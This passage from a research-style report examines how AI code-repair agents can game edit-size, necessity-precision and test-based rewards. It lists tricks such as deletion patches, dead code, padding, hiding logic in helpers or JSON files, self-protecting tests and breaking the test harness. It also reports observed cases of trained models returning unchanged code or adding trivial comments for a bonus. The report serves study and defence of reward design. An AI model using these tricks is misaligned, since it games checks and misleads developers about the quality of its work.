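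Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, by deleting statements, forcing conditions to be true or false, and inserting early returns. Kali's patches passed the tests for 27 of the bugs, compared with 18 for GenProg, and correctly fixed 3.

GenProg searched for patches that passed the tests, so this is evidence of gaming tests, not edit size. But a penalty on size would favour one-line deletions even more. People might not object to such patches either. An earlier study found that developers could maintain GenProg's patches as accurately as human-written ones, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues note that the study does not indicate whether any of the developers noticed that the patches were wrong.

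In the same year, *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues) measured how often such patches *overfit*, meaning that they pass the tests used to build them but not others. The researchers collected 998 faulty programs that students had written for six assignments. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests, so they could build a patch with one set and check it with the other. The median GenProg patch passed every test in the first set but only 75% of those in the second.

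A second tool, TrpAutoRepair, had the same median even though it can make only one edit per patch. Smith and colleagues also found that trimming patches to a minimum did not reduce overfitting, so making a patch smaller does not make it more likely to be correct.

Overfitting occurs in tools that work by trial and error, and Le, Thung and colleagues also found it in tools that derive a patch by analysing a program's meaning.

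### Keeping changes out of the count

An agent can also put code outside the part of the program that a measure covers. Zhu and colleagues compare only the function's body, so code in a new helper function would probably not count. Replacing `p < limit` with `check(p, limit)` would give a token distance of 4, even if `check` contained 200 lines of unrequested validation. Zhong and colleagues avoid this by counting added helper functions as part of the edit.

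Necessity precision (NP) for code has a similar gap, because Goel and colleagues sort files by name and location. They treat a file in a directory called `testing` as a test and a JSON file as configuration, and leave both out of the code score. An agent could remove a long list of pricing rules from the score by moving them into a JSON file, although the program would still depend on them.

Another trick is to leave old code in place instead of deleting it:

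```python
def total(prices, limit):
    return sum(p for p in prices if p <= limit)
    s = 0
    for p in prices:
        if p < limit:
            s = s + p
    return s
```

This version does the same as the rewrite, but its last five lines never run. Its diff has one added line, while the minimal fix has one deleted and one added, so the version with dead code scores better on line count. It also scores better than the rewrite on excess token distance (0.34 against 0.65) and tree edit distance (11 against 16). But a reviewer would have more to read and might waste time working out what the old loop was for.

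### Ratios, trees and complexity

Padding lowers the score that Zhu and colleagues use only if it is already there when the scored edit begins. Padding added in the same patch doesn't help, because every extra token increases both the number of changes and the length they are divided by, which pushes the ratio towards 1. Suppose an agent adds 180 useless tokens to `total` during one request and replaces the 20-token loop during the next. Dividing the replacement's 14 token changes by 200 tokens instead of 20 gives the second edit a score of 0.07 instead of 0.70. This works if the score ignores the first edit, or if the agent makes many more edits later.

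A score that compares attempts with one another, like the size penalty in *QiMeng-PRepair*, doesn't penalise additions that every attempt shares. If every attempt adds the same 50 lines of validation, those lines don't make any attempt larger than the others, so training doesn't favour leaving them out.

Measures that count a moved block as one operation can miss other edits inside that block. BDiff tolerates small differences within a moved block, so it would treat `s = s + abs(p)` as the same line as `s = s + p`. If a score counted only the move, an agent that wrapped the loop in `if prices:` could also add the call to `abs` without raising the score further. If the score counted each consistent rename once, an agent could also change many lines while adding little to the score.

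Cognitive complexity is easy to lower by hiding a condition inside arithmetic:

```python
    for p in prices:
        s = s + p * (p <= limit)
```

Python treats a true comparison as 1 and a false one as 0, so this gives the right total. Removing the `if` lowers the complexity score from 3 to 1, but many programmers would find the new line harder to understand.

### Behaviour that the checks miss

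A behavioural comparison can miss a change that affects only unusual inputs. Suppose an agent makes the minimal fix and also changes the loop to `for p in prices[:1000]`, which ignores everything after the first thousand prices. A comparison that uses baskets of up to 20 prices will never detect this change. An agent that can read the test inputs could also write a special case for each one.

A patch can also interfere with the program that checks it. Qi and colleagues observed this in GenProg's repairs to the PHP interpreter, the program that runs PHP code. The test script was written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched interpreter, so a faulty patch could make the script crash or stop early. The evaluation program checked only part of the result code and could mistake a crash for success. Only 29 of the 196 reported PHP patches actually passed the tests. Running the test script on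 an unmodified interpreter would have prevented this interference.

### Making surplus code look necessary

An agent can raise its NP, the share of units that the tests need, by changing how the patch divides into units. If the agent in the `parse_date` example had put its four changes on neighbouring lines, they would have formed one unit, and the NP would have been 1 instead of 1/4. A new file also counts as one unit, so an agent could put the fix in a new file along with hundreds of unnecessary lines.

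Many agents' patches already have only one code unit. There is no sign that this is an attempt to raise NP, but training on NP could encourage models to merge changes.

Goel and colleagues' ranking of the models hardly changed when they weighted units by line count or excluded single-unit patches. But neither adjustment would prevent a model from gaming the measure by merging surplus code into a needed unit. Weighting by line count would still count the surplus lines as needed, and excluding single-unit patches would exempt a model that merged everything into one unit.

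Smaller units would expose merged code, but an agent could respond by making its changes depend on one another. Scored line by line, the hidden change has an NP of 1/2 because the call to `abs` is unnecessary. Adding the rename protects that call:

```python
def total(prices, limit):
    subtotal = 0
    for p in prices:
        if p <= limit:
            subtotal = subtotal + abs(p)
    return subtotal
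```

Undoing any one of the four changed lines now causes an error or a wrong total, so the NP has doubled to 4/4, even though the patch is more intrusive than before and still miscounts refunds.

If the agent's own tests determine which code counts as needed, the agent can protect surplus code by writing tests for it. For example, a test that expects a refund of 300 to add 300 to the total would make the call to `abs` necessary. Goel and colleagues observed a similar effect as a by-product of ordinary work. When they simulated automatic pruning, agents' tests protected 617 of 2,717 unneeded code units. In patches that contained both new tests and unneeded code, about 38% of the test units referred to names that appeared only in the unneeded code.

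### What trained models have done

There is little direct evidence so far of models gaming rewards for edit size. In what may be the clearest cases, the CROCODIL-trained model returned some functions unchanged, and Microsoft's Copilot model added trivial comments to earn a bonus.

Other researchers have rewarded similarity to a known fix. This can also favour leaving the code unchanged if the score compares whole programs, because the original `total` function already matches the minimal fix in 27 of 28 tokens. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) instead compared the model's patch with the correct one, scoring their similarity in either text or meaning. Rewarding similarity in meaning produced better repairs. Text-similarity scores below 0.5 were unreliable rewards, and replacing them with 0 improved training. The same change did not help the reward based on meaning. These results show that text similarity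 can be a poor training signal, but not that the model had learned to exploit it.

### Lessons from side-effect penalties

Reinforcement learning researchers have faced a similar problem in trying to stop agents from disturbing things unrelated to their task. Listing everything an agent should leave alone is impractical, so some researchers have penalised change in general. This requires a *baseline*, the situation to compare with, just as an edit measure requires an earlier version of the code.

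In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, which penalises an agent for making other situations harder to reach. Breaking a vase is costly because the agent can never get back to a world with an intact vase. In 2019, Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed *attainable utility preservation*. It gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random, and penalises actions that change how well it could achieve them. Leaving out some scaling, the penalties are:

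```
relative reachability = average over situations x of
                        max(0, R(baseline, x) - R(current, x))

attainable utility    = average over extra goals g of
                        |Q(g, action) - Q(g, doing nothing)|
```

R measures how easily the agent can get from one situation to another, and Q is the reward it could expect for a goal after a given action.

The choice of baseline can create bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting situation, the penalty also counts changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a small simulated world where a person was about to eat sushi from a conveyor belt. The agent could reduce its penalty by taking the sushi away first.

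Another baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. In a second simulation, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. It could then lower its penalty by putting the vase back and letting it break. Turner and colleagues avoided this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, so once the agent has saved the vase, the baseline includes the intact vase.

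The same problems could arise in a long editing session if the score rewards small differences between the starting file and the final one. If a colleague fixes a bug during the session, the agent could improve its score by reverting the fix. It could also undo a change requested earlier if the final tests no longer checked for it.

Comparing each edit with the previous version removes those incentives but creates others. An agent would be penalised once for adding stray debugging code and again for removing it, so it would have a reason to leave the code there. The agent could also still use the padding trick. It would be fairer to compare against a version that contains all the requested changes and the colleague's fix but nothing else, though somebody would have to create that version.

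Relative reachability would be a poor measure of how intrusive a code change is. In a project that uses Git, an agent can nearly always restore the old version, so even a complete rewrite would receive almost no penalty.

### Making the correctness check stricter

The simplest defence is to give no credit to patches that fail the tests. Without this rule, leaving `total` unchanged would score better than the minimal fix, with an excess distance of −0.05. Zhu and colleagues and *QiMeng-PRepair* both tested strict rules like this in training, and their models learned to make smaller edits without a general loss of correctness.

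A reward that gives partial credit can favour a patch that doesn't change the program's behaviour. Under the reward in *BoostAPR*, a patch that only added a comment could earn credit for applying cleanly and for passing any tests that the original program already passed.

Even a strict rule depends on the quality of its tests. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) found that adding checks to existing tests, or writing new ones, could expose deletion patches that had previously passed. Qi and colleagues ran GenProg again with tests that exposed its earlier mistakes, and it produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all wrong. After they added a test for each of those two bugs, GenProg produced no patches.

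So better tests blocked the bad repairs without leading to good ones. One likely reason is that GenProg could produce only a narrow range of patches, which rarely included a correct fix. Current language models can write a much wider range of repairs, so they would probably benefit more from stricter tests.

The source of the tests also affects overfitting. Smith and colleagues built patches using either an instructor's tests or automatically generated ones, then ran each patch on the other set. The patches built using the instructor's tests did much better. The generated tests ran every branch of a correct solution, so full branch coverage was not enough to prevent overfitting.

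### Combining measures and keeping some hidden

Measures with different blind spots can catch one another's mistakes. The table scores the minimal fix and three of the gamed patches.

| Patch | Excess token distance | Changed lines | NP by lines | Input that reveals an unwanted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal fix | 0 | 1 | 1/1 | None |
| Condition changed to `p < 1001` | 0 | 1 | 1/1 | A price of 1500 with a limit of 2000 |
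| New first line, old loop left in place | 0.34 | 1 | 1/1 | None |
| Rename with `abs` | 0.30 | 4 | 4/4 | A refund |

Each gamed patch scores worse than the minimal fix in at least one column. If the scores were added together, a good score in one column could offset a bad one in another, so setting a separate limit for each would be safer. These studies did not test whether a model could learn to satisfy several limits while still over-editing. Zhu and colleagues tried only one combination of measures as a reward, edit distance with cognitive complexity, and it backfired.

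Hidden behavioural probes are a promising way to catch patches like the one with `p < 1001`. Goel and colleagues had a language model write probes without seeing the benchmark's tests or the developer's patch. As a check, they removed each of 112 agent code units that the tests had marked as needed, and the probes' results changed every time. Adding probes to the benchmark's tests also raised the share of artificial bugs caught from 77.1% to 84.7%, although only 98 tasks had probes for this experiment.

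Those results show that the probes can find ordinary behavioural changes, but the agents had not been trained to evade them. If developers used the same probes in a reward, a model could gradually learn which changes they miss, even if it never saw the probes. Replacing the probes regularly would make this harder. Some probes should also check the requested behaviour, because a probe that treats the old program's output as correct can detect new damage but cannot confirm that the original bug is gone.

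Developers can also keep a measure out of training and use it only to audit the finished model. Zhu and colleagues did this with line counts and DiffSitter's tree-based counts, but the audit was fairly weak because both measures miss many of the same things that token distance misses.

Added cognitive complexity was a more independent check because the final reward did not include it. In the experiment with one planted bug per program, it fell from 0.425 points before reinforcement learning to 0.113 afterwards, so the smaller edits did not come from packing more branches and nesting into fewer tokens. But complexity would not reveal a fixed limit of 1001 or a miscounted refund. Finding those faults would require running the code on inputs not used in training.
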